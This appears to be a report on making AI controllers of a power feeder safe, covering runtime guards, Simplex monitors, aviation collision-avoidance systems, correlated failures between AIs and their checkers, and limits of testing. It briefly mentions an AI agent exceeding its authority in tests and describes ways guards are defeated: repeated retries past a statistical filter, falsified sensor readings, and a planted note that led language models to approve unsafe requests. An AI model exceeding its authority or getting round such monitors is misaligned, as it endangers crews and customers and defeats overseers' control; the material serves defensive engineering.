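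The new thesis, published in May 2026, starts from the problem that AI can now write software faster than people can verify it. The programme aims to provide open-source tools that let many AI agents build models and proofs while people check the specifications and assumptions. One early idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure connections that now run over the internet. This could protect the commands sent to the feeder's batteries, but it would not show whether those commands keep the voltage within its limit.

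Ammann hopes to reach areas such as energy and transport as the tools improve. For physical systems with neural controllers, she proposes *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A Lyapunov function, for example, assigns each state a number that falls as the system approaches its target. Suppose a controller removes 40% to 60% of the gap between the feeder's voltage and a target of 1.06 in each cycle. The gap is then at most 0.6 times its previous size, so an initial gap of 0.04 shrinks to about 0.003 or less after five cycles. Checking this inequality for one cycle makes it unnecessary to follow every possible sequence of voltages. An AI can search for the certificate, and no one has to trust the AI because a small program checks the result.

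That result would still hold only relative to the model. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists as an open question how quickly its methods can spread beyond cybersecurity.

### What SAGEflex has produced

SAGEflex, an Oxford project in the programme's applications strand, deals with a problem much like the feeder's. It coordinates batteries, heat pumps and other small devices through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error in a simulated grid. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* says that the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this method. The project set out to write rigorous safety specifications, develop test problems and build a software platform. Another objective, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, is to extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper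 approach. The project's two key outputs so far are a training method called GradMAP and a study of using AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency.

*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trained 1,000 small neural networks, one for each simulated home, on a standard test grid with 123 connection points. During operation, each network uses only local information, such as the voltage at its home, and does not communicate with the others. During training, a detailed model of the grid calculates how each device's power affects the voltage, and the method penalises voltages outside 0.95 to 1.05. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

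On one test day, networks trained without the voltage penalty exceeded the limit by up to 0.0362. The penalty reduced this to 0.0095, while total costs rose from $4,452 to $4,724. The voltage still reached 1.0595, so no valid proof could show that these networks always respect the limit. Over 31 consecutive test days, GradMAP had the lowest cost of the methods compared, and its violations were among the lowest.

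The work supplies a useful part of a future guarantee. The grid model is much more detailed than the feeder's one-line formula, and Zhou and colleagues assume that anyone using the method has such a model of their own grid. Each neural network has only eight inputs and 16 hidden neurons, so verifying one should be fairly easy. But a proof for all 1,000 would have to cover their combined effect on the voltage over the 96 quarter-hour steps in a day, for every plausible pattern of weather and household demand.

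## Runtime guards around an untrusted AI

The proof about the feeder's voltage assumed a starting voltage of at most 1.02, and one household's unregistered solar panels made that assumption false. Engineers can't foresee every such change, so they also check the system while it runs. A *runtime guard* is a component that checks an AI's proposed actions during operation and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents guards as a practical complement to tests and proofs, which can't cover everything because a system's surroundings change and models of them are incomplete.

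### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Engineers can try to make an AI trustworthy or put guards around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call these aims "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and argue for the second. They write that further training suppresses many harmful outputs but is bound to be imperfect, because there are an enormous number of defects and each is rare. But when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify its hazards and guard against them from outside the AI. They therefore call aligning opaque models intractable, and consider guarding them difficult but more tractable.

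Their position paper is two pages long and makes more claims than it supports. A year earlier, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) wrote that both approaches have merit, and the case for safe AI is stronger than the later paper suggests. A guard can enforce only the rules that somebody has written down. It can stop a bad restoration plan from electrocuting a crew, but it can't make the plan good. Interventions also have drawbacks, so an AI that constantly needs correcting makes a poor system even if nobody gets hurt. And an agent that exceeds its authority, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests, might find a way to reach the equipment without going through the guard.

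A developer can pursue both aims at once. For certification, the practical question is how much credit the AI gets in the safety argument.

| Credit given to the AI | What the certifier assumes | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI may send any command at the worst possible moment | The guard is sufficient by itself |
| Some | The AI needs correcting no more than a stated number of times a year | That rate, and a guard reliable enough to match it |
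| Full | The AI sends no dangerous commands | The AI's own reliability |

Suppose the feeder's coordinator needs correcting 50 times a year, and the guard fails one time in 1,000. The guard then fails when needed about once in 20 years. If better training reduces the 50 corrections to five, this becomes once in 200 years, provided the guard is no more likely to fail when the AI does. A certifier who doesn't count the AI's reliability toward safety ignores this improvement. That seems right for the crew hazard, which a mechanical lock can prevent by itself, but it would be needlessly strict for a hazard that only interrupts supply.

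### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for an untrusted controller is the *Simplex architecture*. It has an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified, and a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified. A monitor operates a switch between them. In each cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates which states the system could reach before the next check if it carried out the command.
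3. If the simple controller could keep the system safe from every one of those states, the switch lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, usually until the system is well inside its limits again.

The safety argument depends on the set R of *recoverable* states, from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. R is smaller than the set of safe states. A car ten metres from a wall is undamaged, but at 100 km/h its brakes can no longer save it. The argument has three premises:

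- The system starts in R.
- The monitor allows a command only if the system will stay safe and in R until the next check.
- From any state in R, the simple controller keeps the system safe and in R.

The system is therefore safe in every cycle. None of the premises involves the advanced controller, so a grid company could replace its language model without repeating the argument.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), proves a general version of this result. The result requires that the AI has no route to the equipment except through the guard, and that the guard's verdict doesn't depend on anything the AI reports to it. On the feeder, a guard that took its battery readings from the coordinator's summary would break the second condition.

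Wan and colleagues also identify an easy mistake to make with language models. Suppose the guard judges each plan with a statistical test that wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous plans. A language model typically tries again after a rejection, so it can get a dangerous plan accepted without being malicious. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous plans gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and for 50 plans it is 92%.

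To prevent this, the guard can work out the whole set of acceptable commands from its own measurements before it considers any proposal. Engineers then limit the probability that this set contains *any* dangerous command, so repeated attempts no longer increase the risk at that step. With only 2,048 possible commands on the feeder, the guard could check them all.

### Why the guard must act before 1.10

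Suppose each battery takes 30 seconds to go from zero to full power or back, at a steady rate (all the figures in this example are invented). If the coordinator starts all ten at once, the voltage rises by 0.2 in 30 seconds. The guard's fallback is to stop every battery, and it needs three seconds to take effect: up to one second until the next reading, one to calculate and send the command, and one for the batteries to respond. The voltage can rise by 0.02 in that time. The meter may also read 0.005 too low. The guard must therefore act when the reading reaches

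1.10 − 0.02 − 0.005 = 1.075.

A guard that waited for a reading of 1.10 could let the true voltage reach 1.125. When the true voltage is 1.085 and all ten batteries are still speeding up, the feeder is within its limit but already outside R, because the voltage will reach 1.105 before the batteries respond.

The margin reduces how much the batteries can export. Three batteries hold the line voltage at 1.08, which is above the trigger, so only two can export for long. The engineers can recover some output by restricting the coordinator. If other software lets only one battery start at a time, the voltage can rise by only 0.002 in three seconds. The engineers can then raise the trigger to 1.093, and three batteries can export.

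A fourth battery can be added if each one absorbs reactive power, as in the voltage proof, because the four then bring the voltage to about 1.088. However, if the line's resistance and reactance are at the unfavourable ends of their ranges, the voltage could reach 1.0972. The guard would then stop every battery even though the voltage was still within the limit. A more accurate meter or a faster guard would make such needless interventions rarer. Raising the trigger without either improvement would make the guard less safe.

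### Guards in aircraft

The best evidence from operational use comes from fighter aircraft, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that when a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In one case it did so after a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre.

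Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Both organisations helped develop the system, so they have an interest in the figures, but a recovery from a dive with an unconscious pilot is strong evidence in itself. The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, and Israel's F-16s will soon receive it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

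Small civilian aircraft are a harder case. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a route to certification based on three rules: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The second rule means the guard must act as late as it can. A fighter can wait longer because it can pull up hard, whereas certified autopilots generally stay below 2g. Early flight tests suggested that a choice of several escape paths partly makes up for the gentler pull-up.

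LeClair and colleagues report few needless interventions in 53 test flights totaling 61.3 hours. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) found many more in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a much larger study of another version of the same NASA software. They ran the software on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, and it would have intervened needlessly at least once in 34.05% of them, mostly near airports, where pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. They also simulated more than 60,000 situations with a Cessna 172, and the guard protected the aircraft in 98.45% of them.

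Many of the failures in simulation occurred near stalling speed in steep mountains, where the aircraft may already have been beyond recovery. The guard also did worse with climbing left turns (96.61%) than with climbing right turns (98.78%). Hook and colleagues had separately found that the guard's predicted path drifted from the true one in left turns. Errors in a guard's model of the world reduce the protection it provides.

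The NASA software follows the approach of F3269, an ASTM International standard for using runtime assurance to keep complex aircraft functions within safe bounds. Monitors report dangers, and a separate decision module chooses which controller flies the aircraft, so two monitors can't both take control at once. LeClair and colleagues also apply the autopilot's own limits to the guard's commands. If the guard fails and commands an extreme manoeuvre, the autopilot still moves the controls only at its normal rate.

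### Guards around language models

There is much less evidence for guards around language models. Du and Chan recommend passing every model output through a safety filter before it reaches the equipment, but they find that formal assurances often weaken as the models become more capable. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, a language model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator runs a series of checks on the action and records the first one it fails. The benchmark measures whether advice is admissible, but it is not a certified protection system and does not switch controllers in real time.

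*LabGuard* (2026) describes software that turns laboratory rules written in ordinary language into guards for simulated robots with learned controllers. The guards' intervention rate was at most 0.5% on every task, and the robots completed their tasks at least as well as before. These results suggest that needless interventions are rare, but they are weaker evidence of safety, because the logs still contained violations and, in the main experiments, the guard software itself produced those logs. An independent check of the outcomes covered only a controlled pouring test.

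Language models also fail in ways that Simplex wasn't designed for. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) mentions agents that depart from a protocol or whose sequence of steps goes wrong, and describes how to adapt Simplex to these failures as an open question. A coordinator that repeats the same harmless query for hours never breaks a voltage limit, so the guard needs a separate rule to catch it, such as a time limit after which the simple controller takes over.

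### Defence in depth

A guard strong enough to guarantee safety is often crude, so *defence in depth* adds gentler layers that act before it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this arrangement in a nuclear plant, where a control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

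Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same pattern for self-driving cars. The main AI might take an object on the road for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. Simple emergency braking would detect an obstacle at the last moment and stop the car violently. A middle layer, with its own AI and a simpler picture of the road, could earlier treat the object as a possible danger and change lanes. Nobody can strongly assure this layer, but it only has to reduce the number of emergency stops.

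The feeder's existing voltage-dependent limit, which gradually reduces each battery's output above 1.06, could serve as the middle layer. If it handles 49 of the 50 times a year that the coordinator needs correcting, the emergency guard has to act only once a year. The emergency guard then fails when needed about once in 1,000 years with full credit for the middle layer, and still once in 20 years with no credit, although customers would have far fewer interruptions. Engineers have to design the layers together, since a badly tuned middle layer could interrupt supply unnecessarily.

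A guard is also easier to verify if it has a narrow task. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term *micro-ODD* for a small operational design domain fitted to one guard, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". Simple radar and a model of braking may be enough for that domain, but the same guard may be useless outside it. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions.

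A system could therefore have several guards and a detector that selects the right one. The detector is then critical, because a guard that is safe in one domain can be dangerous in another. On the feeder, stopping every battery is safe while the main grid supplies the streets, but during an outage it could cut off the clinic. The detector only has to sense whether the substation is supplying power, which an ordinary electrical contact can do without AI.

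### The human supervisor as a guard

Companies often answer doubts about an AI by promising that a person will supervise it. A human supervisor is another guard, with a reaction time and an error rate. Suppose a feeder operator needs 60 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and act. If the coordinator starts all ten batteries, the voltage reaches 1.22 in 30 seconds. Even if only one battery can start at a time, the voltage can rise by 0.04 before the operator acts. The alarm therefore has to sound at 1.055, and only one battery can export without setting it off.

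Before automatic guards, aviation relied on systems that warned pilots about terrain and left the response to them. LeClair and colleagues write that in military fighters these systems reduced crashes less than intended. Some pilots were unconscious or disoriented. Hook and colleagues report from earlier research that pilots also quickly tuned out warnings that were often false, or switched the system off. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that two F-16 pilots died in crashes into terrain in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the automatic system.

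People are better at decisions that take minutes. A verified workflow can ensure that no restoration plan runs without an operator's approval, but it can't ensure that the approval is correct. Suppose the coordinator submits 200 plans a year, 2% of them are dangerous, and the operator catches 90% of those. The number of dangerous plans that get through then falls from four a year to 0.4, or one every two and a half years. That reduction is useful but much too small to be a crew's only protection. The 90% figure also assumes that the operator stays alert through 196 harmless plans a year and has information that doesn't come from the coordinator. An operator who reads only the coordinator's summary can't notice a crew that the summary omits.

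The supervisor may also override the runtime guard. LeClair and colleagues require that the pilot be able to disconnect the automatic recovery immediately, in case it activates wrongly. This is sensible when a wrong activation could cause a crash, but it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a correct recovery.

### No safe state to fall back on

Simplex assumes that the simple controller can bring the system to a safe state. A parked robot is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A car's emergency stop may cause a rear-end collision, and shutting down a nuclear reactor can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment.

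If the clinic depends on the feeder's batteries during an outage, the engineers have to create the safe state in advance. They could reserve enough charge to run the clinic for four hours and have the guard block every command that would use it. R then contains only states in which the reserve is full. If the outage lasts five hours, R is empty in the final hour and the safety argument no longer applies. Someone still has to decide what to do, but no verified controller can guarantee a good result.

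### Harm that builds up slowly

A guard that checks each action separately will miss harm that accumulates, such as the wear on batteries 1 to 4. A guard can catch this harm if it keeps a running total of it and predicts far enough ahead.

Suppose the clinic needs every battery to last ten years, or 3,650 days. Each battery survives 6,000 discharges, the coordinator uses battery 1 two and a half times a day, and the fallback is a rota with one discharge a day. After 1,566 days, battery 1 has 2,085 discharges left for the remaining 2,084 days. The guard must impose the rota then, more than two years before the battery would have worn out. The logic is the same as for acting at 1.075, but over years instead of seconds. The guard can do this only because someone thought of wear and chose a quantity to count. Harm also accumulates when the coordinator always reconnects the same street last, but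 no meter on the feeder records it.

### A guard that has to perceive

The feeder's guard reads a voltmeter, but a guard for a self-driving car needs information about what is on the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software then kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" or "unknown", and never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same software's picture of the road would have had no prediction of her path to check the car's actions against.

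Wan and colleagues show that better engineering of the guard's decision rule can't solve this problem if the guard lacks information. Take two situations that call for different decisions, such as a stretch of line with a crew on it and the same stretch without one. Let α be the probability that the guard allows a dangerous command in the first situation, and β the probability that it withholds a useful one in the second. Let δ measure how different the two situations look to the guard, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then, for any guard,

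α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the mobile network is down and the guard has no other sign of the crew, δ is 0. A guard that keeps α at 1% must then refuse to close the switch at least 99% of the time when nobody is there. With δ = 0.9, the minimum refusal rate falls to 9%. The guard can be both safe and useful only if it gets better information.

Engineers can sometimes change the task so that the guard needs less perception. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of letting it share the road, and the crew leader's key does something similar on the feeder. If engineers can't change the task, the guard may need its own AI, perhaps with different sensors and training. The second AI helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

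### When nobody can define a correct answer

Some outputs are hard to produce but easy to check. If a language model proposes a battery schedule, ordinary software can simulate the voltage and reject the schedule if the voltage exceeds 1.10, regardless of how the model produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby write that for many other tasks, people judge an answer by the standard "I know it when I see it", and there is no more precise standard for the designer or the guard to use.

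*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) addresses such cases for changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems. Its gate strictly enforces an approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense is probabilistic and depends on how well the developers have calibrated the checks.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for bias by running the AI several times with slightly different inputs. The company could swap the names of two streets that are electrically alike and ask for the restoration plan again. If the order of reconnection changes, the plan depends on something irrelevant. But a coordinator could pass this test every time and still leave the household with medical equipment until last, because nobody had told it about the equipment.

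## Whether the guard fails when the AI fails

A guard that misses one dangerous command in 1,000 protects the feeder well only if its misses are unrelated to the coordinator's mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty meter, the guard may fail just when the coordinator needs correcting.

### Once in a million or once in 10,000

Two events A and B are *independent* if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, so that P(A | B) = P(A). The probability of both is then P(A) × P(B). Let A be a dangerous command from the coordinator, and B a failure of the guard that would let such a command through. If each happens once in 1,000 decisions and they are independent, both happen once in a million decisions.

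Now suppose that bad meter data defeats both once in 10,000 decisions (another invented figure). This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event makes several supposedly separate protections fail together. Each component still fails once in 1,000 decisions overall, but a tenth of those failures now have the same cause. The probability that both fail is

0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001,

which is about 100 times higher than independence predicts. When the coordinator fails, the guard now fails one time in ten. With 50 corrections a year, that means five accidents a year instead of one in 20 years. Removing every other fault from the guard would barely help, because the bad data would still defeat both components.

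Suppose separate tests find that the coordinator and the guard each fail once in 1,000 decisions. The tests could give these rates whether or not the failures share a cause, so a certifier can conclude from the rates alone only that both fail together in at most one in 1,000 decisions. Assuming the failures are independent lowers that figure to one in 1,000,000 without any further evidence.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

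Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Some systems compare just two programs. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two programs disconnected slat and flap control. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither comparison can catch a mistake that both programs make.

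Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It first had to pass 200 acceptance tests, then ran on a million random cases. Knight and Leveson counted a failure on a case if any of the program's 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

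Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared failures, so a common teacher could not explain the result. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

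Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the student programmers in the Knight and Leveson experiment had worked too casually and tested too little. They cited their own later study, in which only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that this study had counted identical faults instead of simultaneous failures, although different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. One of the critics also worked on a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which again found that failures were not independent. A stricter process might well leave fewer common faults, but the critics had no controlled experiment to show it.

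Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and a majority vote of three programs failed in about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the vote would have failed in only about one case if their failures had been independent. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

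### Why separate teams are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that qualified programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

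P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance. Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and it can never be negative, so varying difficulty always makes joint failures more common on average.

Suppose 1% of the feeder's decisions occur in storms, when a tenth of all possible controllers would make a mistake, and none would at other times. The average controller then fails in one in 1,000 decisions (0.01 × 0.1), and two separately developed controllers both fail in one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1²). As before, that is a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent, although this time there is no faulty meter.

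In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the target for the whole system is a failure probability below 10⁻⁹. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough, but Eckhardt and Lee assume that some inputs are harder than others, and the vote then needs 17. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

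The formula gives an average over many possible pairs, so a particular pair may do better. It also assumes that both programs come from the same population. If the guard is a different kind of device, with its own difficulty φ(x), the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ]E[φ] + Cov(θ, φ).

The covariance, Cov(θ, φ), is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both the AI and the guard, but it can be zero or negative if they have different weaknesses. For example, the AI might misinterpret a storm report, but a voltmeter with a fixed limit doesn't use storm reports, so it can't fail that way, although lightning might damage it. The main reason to build the guard by a different method from the AI is to make them less likely to fail on the same inputs.

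### One language model checking another

Two language models may have more in common than two students do. Their training data overlap, they may be versions of the same base model, and on a feeder they would probably receive the same sensor readings.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this excess may arise simply because certain wrong answers are tempting. But models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

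More recent evidence supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model usually had the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

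Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. If the guard is a model checking the coordinator, it may approve a bad restoration plan because it shares the misconception that led the coordinator to propose it.

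Using different models does help. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five programs from different models delivered 44% of the improvement expected under independence, compared with less than 30% for programs from a single model. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

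### Guards that share false evidence

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), the study closest to the feeder's problem, tested guards for AI agents on a simulated distribution grid with 123 connection points and 26 solar systems. Agents asked to let some solar systems export more power, and a guard, which Xia calls a gate, approved or rejected each request. One simulation held the true state of the grid, while the operator had only measurements and a separate grid model built from its records. The 1,654 requests were deliberately difficult, because the safe ones would bring the highest voltage to just below the limit of 1.05 and the unsafe ones would take it slightly above.

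Xia corrupted the evidence in two ways. In the first, an attacker falsified the readings that the solar systems sent through cloud services to lower the estimated voltage. Operators normally detect bad data by looking for readings that disagree with the others, but this grid had few other measurements that could contradict the false ones. In the second, the grid's records contained a mistake, without any attack. The records might assign a solar system to the wrong one of the grid's three phases, understate a line's impedance, or show a voltage control as active when it was off. Other mistakes concerned the settings of transformers, capacitors and switches.

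These are the main results:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false readings | Unsafe requests approved with a wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid model with bad-data detection | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Asks the solar systems for their readings again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
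| Compares the estimate with four smart meters | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Recalculates the voltage from four smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Recalculates, then tries part of the change | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Without bad-data detection, the grid model approved every unsafe request under the attack. Larger margins reduced the damage mainly by blocking useful work. Asking for the readings again barely helped, because the attacker repeated the false values.

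Recalculation adds the predicted voltage rise to a separate meter's reading. Suppose false data put the invented feeder's starting voltage at 1.02. Four batteries would add 0.08, so a guard using those data approves a voltage of 1.10. If a separate meter reads 1.04, the sum is 1.12 and the guard refuses. Merely checking whether the meter agrees with the estimate is less effective, because an attacker can keep the difference within the meter's normal error.

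Good readings also lose much of their value when they are mixed with bad ones. When Xia set the gates to reject about 10% of safe requests during calibration, direct recalculation let through 8.4% of unsafe ones. A gate that merged the same four readings into the overall estimate let through 31.9%. Giving the solar systems' readings much less weight reduced this to 10.4%, but to do this the operator must know in advance which source to distrust.

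The best gate still had a hidden dependence on the solar systems' reported output. It took its starting voltage from the smart meters but used the reported output to predict the voltage rise. An attacker could report that the systems were already near full power, which made the gate predict too small a rise and let 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia removed this dependence by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands, after which attacks designed for this gate succeeded 20% of the time. Wrong phase labels remained a problem because the gate used the same records to interpret the smart meters.

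Xia also tested three Claude models, which did better than expected. Without a gate, none of their decisions under the basic attacks caused a violation, because they usually consulted the smart meters unprompted. But a planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led two of the models to approve a total of three unsafe requests. The best gate blocked all three. In another test, Xia offered two of the models that gate as an optional tool, and they used it in at least 93% of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate's own mistakes caused nearly all the remaining ones.

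The study covers one simulated grid and one family of language models. Its 95% figure is the chance that a gate fails when this attack is used on a borderline request, so it does not measure how often a real grid would fail.

### What a certifier can ask for

A developer who wants credit for two protections should state a bound on their joint failure. Let cᵢ be the frequency of shared cause i, mᵢ the chance that both protections fail when it occurs, and r the frequency of joint failures from all other causes. The total is at most

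c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + r.

For the feeder's bad meter data, c is one in 10,000. If Xia's percentages applied, a guard that used the same data would contribute almost 100 joint failures per million decisions. A guard with separate meters would contribute about three per million, or 20 per million against an attacker who had studied the guard.

The certifier should therefore ask for separate measurements, and engineers can demonstrate most of this separation before deployment. They can trace each of the guard's inputs, including the inputs to its predictions, to its instrument, network and records. They can then deliberately corrupt each source and see whether both protections fail. The tracing might miss a shared clock or power supply, so this evidence supports a claim only about known causes of joint failure.

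The certifier should also ask that the guard use a different method from the AI. The developer can easily show in advance that the guard is a short fixed calculation and not another language model, but this is only a reason to expect the two to fail in different cases. The developer should confirm that they do by running both on the same difficult cases. If each fails in 100 of 10,000 simulated storms and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same storm once on average. Forty shared failures would be strong evidence of a common weakness.

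The numbers in the bound are harder to support. Simulations can estimate mᵢ, as in Xia's study, where the best gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the original attack, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 7.3%. Service records for the same type of meter can help estimate how often it gives bad data. Past records are of little use for predicting how often someone will attack, so for deliberate attacks it seems safer to set cᵢ to 1 and judge the guard by mᵢ alone.

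The remainder, r, is the hardest part to establish before deployment. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify that assumption. For the crew hazard, the crew leader's key protects better because it uses no meter, network or record that the coordinator relies on.

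## How much testing can show

Engineers can trace known causes of failure, but they can't learn from this how often unknown causes lead to failures. The obvious way to find out is to run the finished system and count its failures, which works well for modest safety claims but very badly for the strictest ones.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and its failures are independent of one another. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives

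λ = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n failure-free hours, 3/n is the *95% upper bound* on the failure rate, because a system with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. The rule also works for separate trials. The coordinator sent no wrong close commands in 1,000 simulated storms, which supports the claim that it sends one in fewer than 0.3% of such storms. One failure would have raised the bound to about 0.47%.

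Testing a guard is practical if the claim about its reliability is modest. Showing that it misses at most one dangerous command in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a miss. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that takes 30,000 failure-free trials to show. But showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without one, which is about 342,000 years for a single copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

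Two papers from 1993 made this problem widely known. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other information should expect after t clean hours. They put the probability of surviving another s hours at

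t/(t + s).

If a system completes a test without failing, and nothing else is known about its failure rate, the probability that it will keep running without failure is one half for a further period as long as the test and 1/11, or about 9%, for a period ten times as long.

Developers can fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement, but reliability can grow much more slowly than test time. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious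 tester restarts the count of failure-free hours after each repair.

### What prior confidence adds

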